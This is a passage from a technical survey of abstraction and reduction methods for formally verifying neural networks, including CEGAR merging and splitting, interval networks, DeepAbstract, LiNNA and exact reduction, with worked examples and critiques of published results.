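Liu and colleagues later ran both versions of the same tool on ACAS Xu robustness queries and found that stopping early was better. Each version attempted 900 queries at each of four perturbation sizes, with a one-hour limit. At the smallest size, 0.01, stopping early solved 892 queries and full merging solved 884. At 0.04, stopping early solved 327 and full merging solved 233. Stopping early was also faster on average at every size. Across the two experiments, neither starting point is clearly better, even on this one set of networks. The experiments used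 different properties and time limits, and Elboher and colleagues counted only the time spent inside the verifier. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

The published stopping rule is also flawed because it keeps the merge that caused the violation. Unless the tool runs out of neurons to merge first, the network it returns already violates the property at a known input, so the first call to the verifier must return SAT. Undoing the last merge before that call would avoid this without affecting soundness.

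### Choosing which neuron to split

A spurious counterexample x shows where the abstract network is too high, and a tool can use it to decide which merge to undo. Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron v with the merged neuron v̄ that replaced it. For each incoming connection, with weight w in the original and w̄ in the abstract network, they compute

|w − w̄| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|.

A neuron's score is the largest of these products. The weight difference measures how much merging changed the neuron in general, and the activation difference measures how much this matters at x. The tool splits off the neuron with the highest score.

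Their example returns to the three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). All three are inc, so merging them gives weights (4, −1). Suppose the verifier returns the spurious counterexample (1, 0). The original neurons then have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The scores are:

| Neuron | Largest weight difference | Activation difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
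| v₁ | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The tool therefore separates v₁ and leaves v₂ and v₃ merged.

The score leaves out the outgoing weights, which determine how far the output falls. In this example, v₃ has an outgoing weight of 4, and v₁ and v₂ have outgoing weights that add up to 8, so the merged network outputs 12 × 4 = 48 at (1, 0). Separating v₃ lowers its value from 4 to 2, which lowers the output by 8. Separating v₁ lowers its value by 3, so the output falls by three times its outgoing weight. If that weight were 2, the output would fall by only 6, and v₃ would be the better choice despite its lower score.

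A single split may not be enough to remove the counterexample x. The loop of Elboher and colleagues calls the verifier after every refinement step, so the verifier may find x again. NARv keeps refining until x no longer violates the property, and only then calls the verifier. Checking x after each step takes just one evaluation of the abstract network.

NARv must also be able to undo Freeze, the operation that replaces a neuron with a constant. It scores a frozen neuron by the distance between the constant and the neuron's true value at x. It scores a merged neuron by comparing the values of the original neurons at x with the value of the merged one. It then undoes the highest-scoring step it is allowed to undo.

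### The order in which steps can be undone

NARv can't always undo a given step, because other steps may rely on it. In the previous section's example of two merges in adjacent layers, v₁ feeds v₃ and v₄ with weights 1 and 4, and v₂ feeds them with weights 4 and 1. Merging v₁ with v₂ and then v₃ with v₄ gives a connection of weight 5.

Now suppose a tool undoes only the merge of v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ and v₄ merged. Each of v₁ and v₂ then has a weight of 4 to the merged pair, because 4 is the larger of its two original weights. If v₁ and v₂ both have value 1, and their merged neuron also had value 1, the sum entering the next layer rises from 5 to 8. The refinement has made the abstract network less accurate. The network still over-approximates the original, so it can't produce a false proof, but its output may have risen at the input the refinement was meant to rule out.

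Undoing a Freeze too early causes a similar problem. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x₁),  b = ReLU(x₂),  v = ReLU(a + b),  y = v.

In the original network, the output is x₁ + x₂, so v is at most 2. Merging a and b gives one neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with an outgoing weight of 2, and freezing v at its original bound sets the output to 2 everywhere. At (1, 0.5) the original outputs 1.5. If the tool undoes only the Freeze, v takes its value from the merged neuron, and the output there rises from 2 to 2 × 1.5 = 3. This can happen because 2 is an upper bound on v in the original network but not after a and b are merged.

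Liu and colleagues prevent this with a dependency graph. They start from the reordered sequence of steps that they used to prove soundness, with all the freezing before the merging. They then record two kinds of dependency:

- Any step depends on every earlier Freeze in a later layer of the network.
- A merge depends on the merges that produced the neurons it combines, and on every earlier merge in the layers directly before and after its own.

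NARv may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. Liu and colleagues prove that a refinement chosen this way satisfies both inequalities, N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x). In the example with v, the merge of a and b depends on the Freeze, so NARv must undo the merge first. This leaves the output at 2. If the counterexample remains, NARv can then undo the Freeze and recover the original network.

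The rule is sufficient but sometimes stricter than necessary. If the tool had merged v₃ and v₄ first, the final weight would have been 8. Undoing that merge while v₁ and v₂ stay merged would give v₃ and v₄ weights of 5 each. This is an improvement, but the dependency graph forbids it.

Elboher and colleagues use no such graph. They describe the abstract network by the groups of neurons it merges, and they state that splitting any group never raises the output. But their formula for the merged weights covers only the case where the neuron in the preceding layer is unmerged, so it doesn't determine whether the weight here is 5 or 8. If the weight is 8, which comes from taking the maximum before the sum, splitting either group is safe in this example. If it is the tighter 5, their statement is false, as the rise from 5 to 8 shows.

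### Raising the threshold along with the output

Merging raises the network's output, so Cohen and colleagues also raise the threshold in CEGARETTE ("CEGAR Enhanced by TighTEning") to try to reduce spurious counterexamples. If the abstract network's output is at least d above the original's for every allowed input, the verifier can check the abstract network against c + d instead of the original threshold c. An UNSAT answer means that N̄(x) ≤ c + d, so N(x) ≤ N̄(x) − d ≤ c, and the property holds.

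The paper's example network has one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. Both ReLUs are active, so the original network computes N(x) = 3·10x + 4·x = 34x. Merging the two neurons gives an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 7, so N̄(x) = 70x. The property is that the output does not exceed 800. It holds for the original network, whose output is at most 34 × 21 = 714, but the merged network violates it, with an output of 1,400 at x = 20. Ordinary CEGAR would have to split the merged neuron, which restores the original network, and verify that instead.

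To find d, CEGARETTE runs bound propagation on both networks. Let l′ be a lower bound on the abstract network's output and u an upper bound on the original's. The shift is

d = max(0, l′ − u).

Here l′ = 1,400 and u = 714, so d = 686 and the new threshold is 1,486. The merged network never exceeds 70 × 21 = 1,470, so the verifier returns UNSAT without any refinement. CEGARETTE recomputes the shift after each refinement. The loop still terminates because once the network is fully refined, its lower bound can't exceed its upper bound, so d = 0 and the query is the original one.

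The method is sound, but a short calculation shows that a positive shift cannot prove anything new. Suppose that d > 0 and that the verifier returns UNSAT for the shifted query. Then every allowed x satisfies

N̄(x) ≤ c + l′ − u.

But l′ is a lower bound, so N̄(x) ≥ l′. Together these inequalities give l′ ≤ c + l′ − u, which simplifies to u ≤ c. Since u is an upper bound on the original's output, bound propagation had proved the property before the verifier started. In the example, the tool computed u = 714 to find the shift, and 714 ≤ 800 proves the property.

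The shift doesn't help when u > c either, because it rules out no counterexamples. The shifted threshold c + l′ − u is then below l′, so the abstract network's output exceeds it at every allowed input. The verifier must return SAT, and it can return any allowed input as the counterexample. The unshifted threshold c is even lower, so every allowed input is a counterexample with that threshold too.

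Changing the threshold in the example shows how the two proofs compare. The bound on the original is 714 throughout, and the shift is always 686:

| Threshold c | Does u = 714 prove the property? | Shifted threshold | Answer for the merged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Yes | 1,486 | UNSAT |
| 750 | Yes | 1,436 | SAT, and spurious |
| 700 | No | 1,386 | SAT at every allowed input |

At c = 750 the property holds and the bound u proves it, but the merged network's output reaches 1,470, so CEGARETTE would refine the network. The shifted query succeeds only if c is at least 784, while the bound alone is enough if c is at least 714. The gap of 70 is how much the merged network's output varies over the allowed inputs. In general, the shifted query succeeds only if c exceeds u by at least the difference between the abstract network's maximum and l′, so it is never a stronger test than u ≤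 c and is usually weaker.

This follows from the algorithm Cohen and colleagues published. They don't discuss the implication, and their released program may differ from the algorithm in ways that matter. In their experiments, CEGARETTE finished many more queries than ordinary CEGAR, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the bounds. On ACAS Xu, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, the same number as ordinary CEGAR, when it used interval bound propagation, the loosest of the three methods they tried. With tighter symbolic bounds, it finished 851.

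That pattern is consistent with the calculation. Loose bounds rarely make l′ larger than u, and when d = 0 the query is the same as in ordinary CEGAR. Tight bounds produce positive shifts more often, but they also prove more properties directly. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two runs that finished 397 queries recorded different numbers of timeouts. A better test would be to run the same bound propagation on the original network first, stop if u ≤ c, and otherwise use ordinary CEGAR. Cohen and colleagues' baseline was ordinary CEGAR without this step.

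The underlying idea could still work if d were computed differently. CEGARETTE subtracts the original's highest possible output from the abstract network's lowest, even though these may occur at different inputs. In the example, the original's highest output is at x = 21 and the abstract network's lowest is at x = 20. At any single input, the gap is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720. Bounding this gap directly would give a larger shift, and the calculation above would no longer apply. For instance, if merging raised the output by exactly 5 everywhere, a shift of 5 would make the small query equivalent to the original one, even where bound propagation on the original was inconclusive.

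### Reusing the search from the previous round

After each refinement, the basic loop verifies the new network from scratch, even though it may differ from the previous one by a single split. Residual reasoning, a method by Elboher and colleagues, carries some of the verifier's conclusions from one round to the next. They modify the Reluplex algorithm to record combinations of on/off states that it has ruled out, and use these records to skip parts of the next search.

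In their example, the verifier checks whether a network's output can exceed 14 when its two inputs lie between 0 and 1. The abstract network merges two inc neurons, v₁ and v₂, into a neuron v. The verifier first rules out counterexamples with v on, then finds one with v off, at the input (0, 1), where the abstract network outputs 16. The original outputs only 9 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool splits v back into v₁ and v₂.

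The refined network has no counterexample in which v₁ and v₂ are both on. If it had one at some input x, the abstract network's output at x would also exceed 14, because it is at least as high as the refined network's. The merged neuron v would be on at x too, because each of its incoming weights is the larger of the two original ones and the values it receives are non-negative. But the verifier has already ruled out every counterexample with v on. The tool therefore stores the clause "v₁ is off or v₂ is off". If the next search sets v₁ to on, it can set v₂ to off and skip the other case. The states are reversed for dec neurons, so if the verifier rules out the case where the merged neuron is off, at least one of the two original neurons must be on.

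The same argument supports a stronger clause than the one Elboher and colleagues store. The sum entering v is at least as large as the sum entering v₁ and the sum entering v₂, so v is on whenever either of them is on. Ruling out every counterexample with v on therefore rules out every counterexample with v₁ or v₂ on. The verifier could fix both v₁ and v₂ to off, which leaves one of the four on/off combinations, whereas the stored clause leaves three. In their example, v has the same incoming weights as v₁, so v₁ is on exactly when v is.

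The tool can use a stored clause only when the new search has made the same choices as the old one for all neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in v's layer. Its choices for the two neurons that replace v must also match the old choice for v. Finally, the new search must already have set every inc neuron in later layers to on and every dec neuron there to off. These states also hold in the abstract network, because its inc neurons have values at least as high as in the refined network and its dec neurons have values at least as low. An inc neuron that is off in the refined network, however, may be on in the abstract one. The example automatically meets the condition on later layers because v is in the last hidden layer. For a neuron in an early layer, the clause applies only after the search has fixed every later neuron, when much of the work is already done.

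Residual reasoning is also less flexible than the basic loop. It needs a modified verifier, whereas the basic loop can use any sound and complete verifier that returns counterexamples. The published tool also undoes merges in reverse order, so it can't use a score to choose the split most likely to remove the counterexample. On ACAS Xu queries, it visited 21.5% fewer search states on average than the version without stored clauses. Recording and applying the clauses took about 82 of an average 885 seconds, so the method is faster only when the smaller search saves more time than that.

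### Replacing some verifier calls with attacks

Coarse abstract networks often violate the property at many inputs, but finding one of these inputs with a complete verifier takes a lot of computation. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tries an adversarial attack first and calls the verifier only when the attack fails. It uses the same merging and splitting as CEGAR-NN, Elboher and colleagues' tool.

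The attack is projected gradient descent. Zhao and colleagues express the property as a loss function that increases as the network approaches a violation. The attack starts from a randomly perturbed input and changes each input value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. If a value leaves the allowed range, the attack moves it back to the nearest limit. It repeats this until it finds a violation or reaches a step limit, and it can restart from another random point to avoid getting stuck.

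CLEVEREST runs this attack on each new abstract network. If the attack finds a violation, the tool evaluates the original network on that input and returns SAT if the violation is real. If it is spurious, the tool refines the abstract network and attacks again, without calling the verifier. If the attack finds nothing, the verifier checks the abstract network as in the ordinary loop. A failed attack may have missed a violation, so every UNSAT answer still requires at least one call to the verifier, which keeps the method sound.

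In the best case, the tool uses attacks alone to rule out every network that is too coarse, and calls the verifier only once, on a network accurate enough to prove the property. If the property is false, an attack may find a real violation before the verifier runs at all. Zhao and colleagues note that this approach may not help with ordinary software or hardware, where finding errors by testing is much harder. They also use attacks while building the first abstract network, to avoid merging too far.

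On 90 ACAS Xu queries about the "clear of conflict" advisory, CLEVEREST solved 62 within the time limit and CEGAR-NN solved 41. On the queries that both solved, CLEVEREST took 2,076 seconds on average, compared with 3,584 for CEGAR-NN. The attacks mean that spurious counterexamples take less computation to find, but the tool still has to refine the network after each one. If only a network close to full size is accurate enough to prove the property, the verifier must still solve the query on that network.

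## What other ways are there to shrink the network, and what does each guarantee?

The merging rule of Elboher and colleagues first enlarges the network with copies of its neurons, and it gives only an upper limit on a single output. Several other methods avoid both restrictions. They differ in what they merge and in what bounds the resulting error, which determines whether a proof about the small network also holds for the original. Some produce small networks that classify almost as accurately as the original, but proofs about those networks don't carry over to it.

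### Simplifying the activation function

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) credits the first use of abstraction in neural network verification to Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who published their method in 2010. They worked with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x). They cut its input axis into short segments and, on each segment, let the output be anything between the sigmoid's values at the two ends. The network then becomes a set of linear inequalities plus a choice of segment for each neuron.

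On the segment from 0 to 0.5, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, so the abstract neuron may output any value in that range. If we halve the segment to run from 0 to 0.25, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.56. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the output range for a segment of width p is at most p/4 wide. The abstract neuron can still produce every output of the real neuron, so an UNSAT result also holds for the original network. After a spurious counterexample, the tool can try again with shorter segments.

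This method simplifies what each neuron computes but leaves the network at full size. Shorter segments give the solver more cases to consider.

### Weights that are ranges

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges neurons and accounts for the error by replacing weights with ranges. In the resulting interval neural network, each connection has a lower and an upper limit, and its weight can take any value in between. A single input can therefore lead to many outputs. If these always include the original network's output, a property proved for all of them also holds for the original.

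Each new range runs from the smallest to the largest of the original weights, but the range on a merged neuron's outgoing connection must also be multiplied by the number of neurons merged into it. Without this multiplication, the method is unsound. In the paper's counterexample, one input feeds two neurons, which both feed the output, and every weight is 1. When the input is 1, the output is 2. After the two neurons are merged, each unmultiplied range contains only the number 1, so the merged network outputs 1 and misses the true value. Multiplying the outgoing range by 2 gives a weight of 2 and the correct output. In a larger example, two merged neurons feed another merged pair through weights of 7, 10, 8 and 11, so the range from 7 to 11 becomes [14, 22].

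To see why this factor is enough, let the two neurons have values a and b, at least one of them positive, and outgoing weights r and s. The next neuron receives

r·a + s·b = 2w · (a + b)/2,  where w = (r·a + s·b)/(a + b).

ReLU outputs are never negative, so w is a weighted average of r and s and lies between them. The merged network can reproduce the original sum when the merged neuron has the value (a + b)/2 and the connection has the weight 2w, both of which are within the allowed ranges.

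The earlier example had h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) and y = h₁ + 2h₂. Merging h₁ and h₂ into one interval neuron gives incoming weights [1, 2] and [1, 3] and an outgoing weight of 2 × [1, 2] = [2, 4]. At (1, 1) the neuron's value lies between 2 and 5, so the output lies between 4 and 20. The original network outputs 11 there, and the one-sided merge gave an upper bound of 15. The interval network has a looser upper bound, but it also gives a lower bound and needs no copies.

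The interval network is also sound for negative inputs, which could make the one-sided merge unsound. At (−1, 1), the original network outputs 4, but the one-sided merge outputs 3. In the interval network, the sum entering the merged neuron lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 8, which includes 4. These bounds hold because each weight range still contains the weights of both original neurons.

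The ranges become very loose when merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign. If two neurons have similar values and weights of 1 and −1, their contributions nearly cancel, but the merged connection can multiply the neuron's value by anything in [−2, 2]. If we merge a layer of 50 neurons whose outgoing weights run from −1 to 1, the range becomes [−50, 50]. Six such layers in a row can multiply a value by up to 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10^10.

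Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested their method on ACAS Xu. Keeping more neurons increased the verification time and tightened the output range. But the range also varied considerably between groupings with the same number of neurons, and they had no rule for finding a good grouping. Ashok and colleagues note that they chose the neurons to merge at random.

INNAbstract, a later method by Boudardara and colleagues (2023), extends interval networks to activation functions such as tanh. Ladner and Althoff (2023) observe in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that it can shrink an ACAS Xu network to 10 neurons in total, but that its output sets then have a radius of up to 10^17. Any property proved on such a network would also hold for the original, but the verifier can't prove any of the required properties with ranges this wide.

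### Merging neurons that behave alike on sample inputs

DeepAbstract, the method of Ashok and colleagues, uses data to decide which neurons to merge. It feeds sample inputs through the network and records each neuron's value on every sample. Within each layer, it then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group neurons with similar recorded values. The tool keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each group and leaves its incoming weights unchanged. It deletes the others and adds their outgoing weights to those of the neuron it keeps.

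If the neurons in each group agree exactly on the samples, the small network gives the same outputs as the original on those samples. Otherwise there is an error, which Ashok and colleagues bound one layer at a time. Let err^(ℓ) be the vector of differences between the two networks' values in layer ℓ, and let ε^(ℓ) hold each neuron's distance from the neuron that represents it, measured on the samples. Then

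|err^(ℓ+1)| ≤ |W^(ℓ) · err^(ℓ)| + ε^(ℓ+1),

where W^(ℓ) contains the weights from layer ℓ to the next layer. The first term is the error that arrives from earlier layers, and the second is the error that the new merges add. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so it adds nothing to the bound.

If we know the size of each error but not its sign, we must replace the weights in this formula with their absolute values. Two errors of up to 0.1, with weights 1 and −1, can add up to 0.2. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 can multiply an error by 10. Four layers of such neurons can multiply it by 10,000, so merging in early layers is much riskier than merging in late ones.

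Ashok and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. They used DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier based on abstract interpretation, to check local robustness on 200 images. They ran DeepPoly on the reduced network, then widened the bounds it computed for each layer by the distances ε so that the bounds would also cover the original network. They call this step lifting the proof.

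| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Share of neurons removed | Images proved robust | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeepPoly alone) | 0% | 197 | 48 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

Removing 14.7% of the neurons reduced the time by a quarter, and two fewer images could be verified. Clustering and lifting together took only 18 seconds. Removing another 85 of the 1,800 neurons saved only two more minutes, and no images could then be verified. DeepPoly still proved the reduced network robust on 196 images, but the lifted bounds had become too wide to prove anything about the original network.

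The network has many more neurons than it needs for classification. In a separate test, Ashok and colleagues removed 39.9% of the neurons from a 6×300 network, and its accuracy on test images fell by only 0.2%. Lifting stopped working at about half that share.

Ashok and colleagues' most striking speed-up comes from another experiment, in which they did not lift proofs to the original network. On a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, DeepPoly ran out of time after an hour. After clustering removed 61.7% of the neurons, it finished in under 21 minutes, plus about three and a half minutes for the clustering. They treated the smaller network as a replacement for the original, so the proof applies to the system in use only if an engineer deploys the smaller network.

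A sample-based method also needs suitable data. Ashok and colleagues did not test their method on ACAS Xu, partly because its training data are hard to obtain. They also suspected that its 50-neuron layers have too little redundancy to exploit.

### Whether samples can bound the error over a whole region

A robustness proof must cover every input that P allows, but DeepAbstract measures its distances only on samples. Ashok and colleagues present the lifting step as sound, but their proof relies on the unjustified assumption that a distance ε measured on the samples also limits how far two neurons' bounds can differ over the whole region around an image.

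For example, take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(2x − 0.5),  y = h₁ + h₂.

At the sample x = 0.5, both neurons have the value 0.5, so DeepAbstract would merge them with ε = 0. If it keeps h₁, the small network computes 2·ReLU(x). If P allows x between 0.4 and 0.6, the small network's output never exceeds 1.2, and lifting leaves this bound unchanged because ε = 0. The tool would report y ≤ 1.2 as proved for the original network, but at x = 0.6 the original outputs 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

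A smaller region doesn't solve the problem. If x may differ from 0.5 by up to d, the lifted bound is 1 + 2d, but the original reaches 1 + 3d. More samples would help here, because any second sample would show that the neurons differ, but they would help much less with images. The region around an MNIST image has 784 dimensions and about 10^236 corners, and two neurons that agree on every sample can still differ at one of those corners.

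A second theorem in *DeepAbstract* gives a direct robustness check based on the difference between the small network's output at a perturbed input and the original network's output at the unperturbed input. This check has a different gap, because robustness depends on the original network's output at the perturbed input, which the theorem does not bound.

At least 192 of the 195 lifted proofs still reached a true conclusion, because DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of the 200 images on the original network. The distances ε also contain some slack, because each one combines a neuron's differences over all the samples and is at least as large as the difference on any single sample. But this slack isn't guaranteed to cover the differences on inputs between the samples, so a lifted proof is strong evidence of robustness, not a guarantee.

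The error formula is sound if ε actually bounds the distance over the region. In the example, h₂ − h₁ = x − 0.5 on the inputs that P allows, so the two neurons differ by at most 0.1. Adding this to the small network's maximum gives 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, which is the original network's true maximum.

### Linear combinations of neurons

Two members of the DeepAbstract group later developed a more flexible form of merging. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of several others in the same layer. Its tool, LiNNA, first chooses a set of neurons to keep, called the basis. It then uses least squares to find the weighted sum of basis neurons that best reproduces each deleted neuron on the samples.

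To delete a neuron, LiNNA multiplies its outgoing weights by each basis neuron's coefficient and adds the results to that basis neuron's outgoing weights. Suppose the deleted neuron has outgoing weights of 1 and 2, and its value is always twice that of a basis neuron with outgoing weights of −1 and 3. The basis neuron's new weights are −1 + 2·1 = 1 and 3 + 2·2 = 7, and the next layer receives the same sums as before. DeepAbstract could miss this redundancy, because the two neurons' values may be far apart even though one determines the other.

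LiNNA kept more accuracy than DeepAbstract at every size Chau and colleagues tested on an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons. On MNIST networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, it removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Choosing the neurons whose values vary most across the samples gave a basis in about a second. An exhaustive step-by-step search took 47 seconds and gave slightly better accuracy.

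Chau and colleagues also tried deleting 10 percentage points more of the network than they wanted, then restoring the neurons whose replacements fitted worst. The resulting network was more accurate than one cut directly to the target size. This resembles the refinement step in CEGAR, but the "counterexamples" that guide it are inputs that the two networks label differently. A reduced network that agrees with the original on many images may still disagree on others.

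They state their error bound only for inputs in a set X on which they know how well the replacements fit. With L layers in total, the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

b · (1 − a^(L−1)) / (1 − a).

Here b is proportional to the largest replacement error on X, and a depends on the size of the weights. For a network with six hidden layers (L = 8), the bound is 127b if a = 2 and about 1.1 million times b if a = 10.

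If X is the finite set of samples, the theorem is of little use for verification, because one could run the original network on all of them. Covering a region requires the largest replacement error over that region, which the samples don't provide. Chau and colleagues measured the errors on images that LiNNA had not used. These errors were on average far smaller than the largest errors on the samples, but for some neurons the worst error was larger. They leave it to future work to derive a guarantee from the fact that the errors are usually small, and describe LiNNA as a stand-alone transformation rather than a verifier.

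Chau and colleagues compare LiNNA with bisimulation, which Prabhakar adapted to neural networks in 2022. Bisimulation treats two neurons as equivalent if their biases and corresponding incoming weights differ by at most δ. This test uses no samples, so the error bound holds for every input, but the bound grows even faster with depth. For three layers of 100 ReLU neurons whose weights have a norm of 1, the formula they quote multiplies the error from a single layer by 40,201. In their experiments, bisimulation also produced less accurate networks than either DeepAbstract or LiNNA.

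### Merging by bounds computed over the whole region

Ladner and Althoff's method bounds each neuron's output over the inputs that P allows, so without relying on samples, it can use the fact that many neurons barely change near a given image.

One method groups neurons into "merge buckets", where every neuron's value stays within a tolerance δ of some common value. It deletes the neurons in a bucket and adds their possible contributions to the biases in the next layer. If a deleted neuron's value lies between l and u and its outgoing weight is w, its contribution lies between w·l and w·u, with the ends swapped if w is negative. The bias therefore becomes an interval that covers every possible contribution from the deleted neurons, so the small network's set of possible outputs always includes the original's output.

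Ladner and Althoff call this merging, but each neuron in a bucket contributes its own range to the next layer, and the common value does not appear in the final network. The method is closer to Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation, which replaces a neuron with whichever of its two bounds is worse for the property. Ladner and Althoff's method keeps both bounds, so there is no need to know which is worse. It therefore needs no inc and dec copies, and it works with several outputs and with activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

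Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, use the same construction in a design for verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check. Their example has four inputs close to 1 and five hidden neurons. Over the allowed inputs, the first three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and they feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them gives the output a bias of

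1·[0, 0] + 1·[0, 0] − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45].

The other two neurons have the ranges [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and the weights −5 and 1. Together they contribute between 0.3 and 1.1, so the output lies between −0.25 and 0.65. The property requires the output never to be negative, which interval arithmetic can't settle, so a verifier would have to analyze how the two neurons vary together.

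In that paper, Elboher and colleagues give the output range as [−0.05, 0.45], which does not follow from their own intervals. They then use these two numbers as the limits of the bias when encoding the query for a verifier. With that bias, the two remaining neurons could never produce an output below 0.25, but the original network outputs 0.2 when every input is 1. The mistake is in the example, not the method. With the correct bias range of [−0.55, −0.45], the possible outputs include the true one. They leave implementation and evaluation for future work, so the paper contains no measurements of time or proof size.

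Ordinary verifiers require biases to be single numbers, but an interval bias can be encoded in two simple ways. One replaces the equation for a neuron's sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. The other adds an input that can take any value in the interval and connects it directly to the neuron. Both encodings lose information when a deleted neuron fed several neurons in the next layer. Those neurons all received the same value from it in the original network, but in the small network each has its own interval, and the values chosen from these intervals can vary independently.

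The worked example shows how the three sound methods compare. Let P allow inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5), so that h₁ lies between 1.2 and 1.8. These are the lowest and highest possible outputs:

| Network | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| h₁ replaced by an interval bias | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| One-sided merge | no limit given | 9 |
| Merge with interval weights | 1.6 | 12 |

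The interval bias gives exact upper and lower bounds on y because h₁ and h₂ reach their extremes at the same inputs and both push y in the same direction. If the output were 2h₂ − h₁, the original network's output would range from 2 to 3. Replacing h₁ with an interval would widen that range to 1.4 to 3.6, because the small network could combine the highest h₂ with the lowest h₁.

### How much the tolerance contributes

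A larger tolerance δ deletes more neurons but widens the intervals. Ladner and Althoff's tool chooses δ automatically. It starts with a very small share of the neurons and increases the share each time it fails to prove the property, until, if necessary, it returns to the original network. Unlike CEGAR, it does not use counterexamples to decide what to restore. It computes each layer's bounds just before using them, so it doesn't have to analyze the full-size network first.

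On three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, the tool kept between 5% and 15% of the neurons on average and still proved robustness for all the sampled images at a perturbation size of 0.01. This is a much larger reduction than DeepAbstract could achieve with lifted proofs. But the small network is valid only for the P that produced it, so the tool must build a new one for every image, whereas DeepAbstract builds one for the whole data set.

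Another experiment shows where the reduction comes from. Ladner and Althoff varied δ on two networks with six layers of 200 neurons, one with sigmoid activations and one with ReLUs. At a perturbation size of 0.005, they measured the share of neurons that remained and the share of images that the tool could still prove, out of those it could prove on the original:

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: images proved | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: images proved |
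|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51.5% | 100% | 56.1% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |

A larger tolerance δ makes the sigmoid network smaller but less accurate. For the ReLU network, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 deleted almost no additional neurons, but the tool completed about a quarter fewer proofs. Ladner and Althoff explain that most of the deleted ReLU neurons received only negative sums over the whole region. These neurons output exactly 0, so the tool deletes them at any tolerance without error, and nearly all the useful reduction in this network was therefore exact.

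The gains were smaller on ACAS Xu. For one property, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and the average verification time, including the reduction, fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The verifier split the input region into smaller pieces and used the same reduced network for all of them. This is sound because bounds that hold over the whole region also hold over any part of it.

### Reductions that leave the output unchanged

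A tool can also use only exact reductions. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, use bound propagation to find the stable neurons, which are either always off or always on. They delete the ones that are always off. A neuron that is always on passes on its weighted sum, so its effect on the next layer is linear. They can therefore combine several such neurons into fewer.

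Suppose that two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and feed three hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  b = ReLU(x₁ + 1),  c = ReLU(2x₂).

None of the three sums is ever negative, so each neuron equals its sum. If the outputs are y₁ = a + b + c and y₂ = a − c, then y₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Two neurons are enough to compute them:

p = ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1),  q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1),  y₁ = p,  y₂ = q − 1.

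The added 1 in q keeps its sum from becoming negative, and y₂ subtracts it again. In general, any number of always-on neurons in a layer can be reduced to one for each neuron in the next layer. Zhong and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last hidden layer, because shrinking a layer reduces the number of neurons needed to replace the always-on ones in the layer before it. If the network has a single output, all the always-on neurons in its last hidden layer are reduced to one.

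The small network gives the same output as the original for every input in P, so both UNSAT and SAT answers carry over. There are no spurious counterexamples, so no refinement is needed. On a ReLU network, Ladner and Althoff's method gives the same guarantee if δ is set to 0 and only the neurons that are always off are deleted, but this leaves all the always-on neurons in place. Bisimulation with δ = 0 is also exact, but it requires neurons with identical incoming weights and biases, which Chau and colleagues note virtually never occur in practice.

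Exact reduction does not change the unstable neurons, so an exact verifier may still have to check as many on/off combinations as before. Each case takes less time, though, because the verifier propagates bounds through fewer neurons and solves smaller linear programs. Zhong and colleagues report deleting a large share of the neurons in their test networks, which let the verifiers settle more queries within the time limit. To reduce the number of cases, a tool has to merge or replace unstable neurons and accept some error.

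### Pruning and distillation

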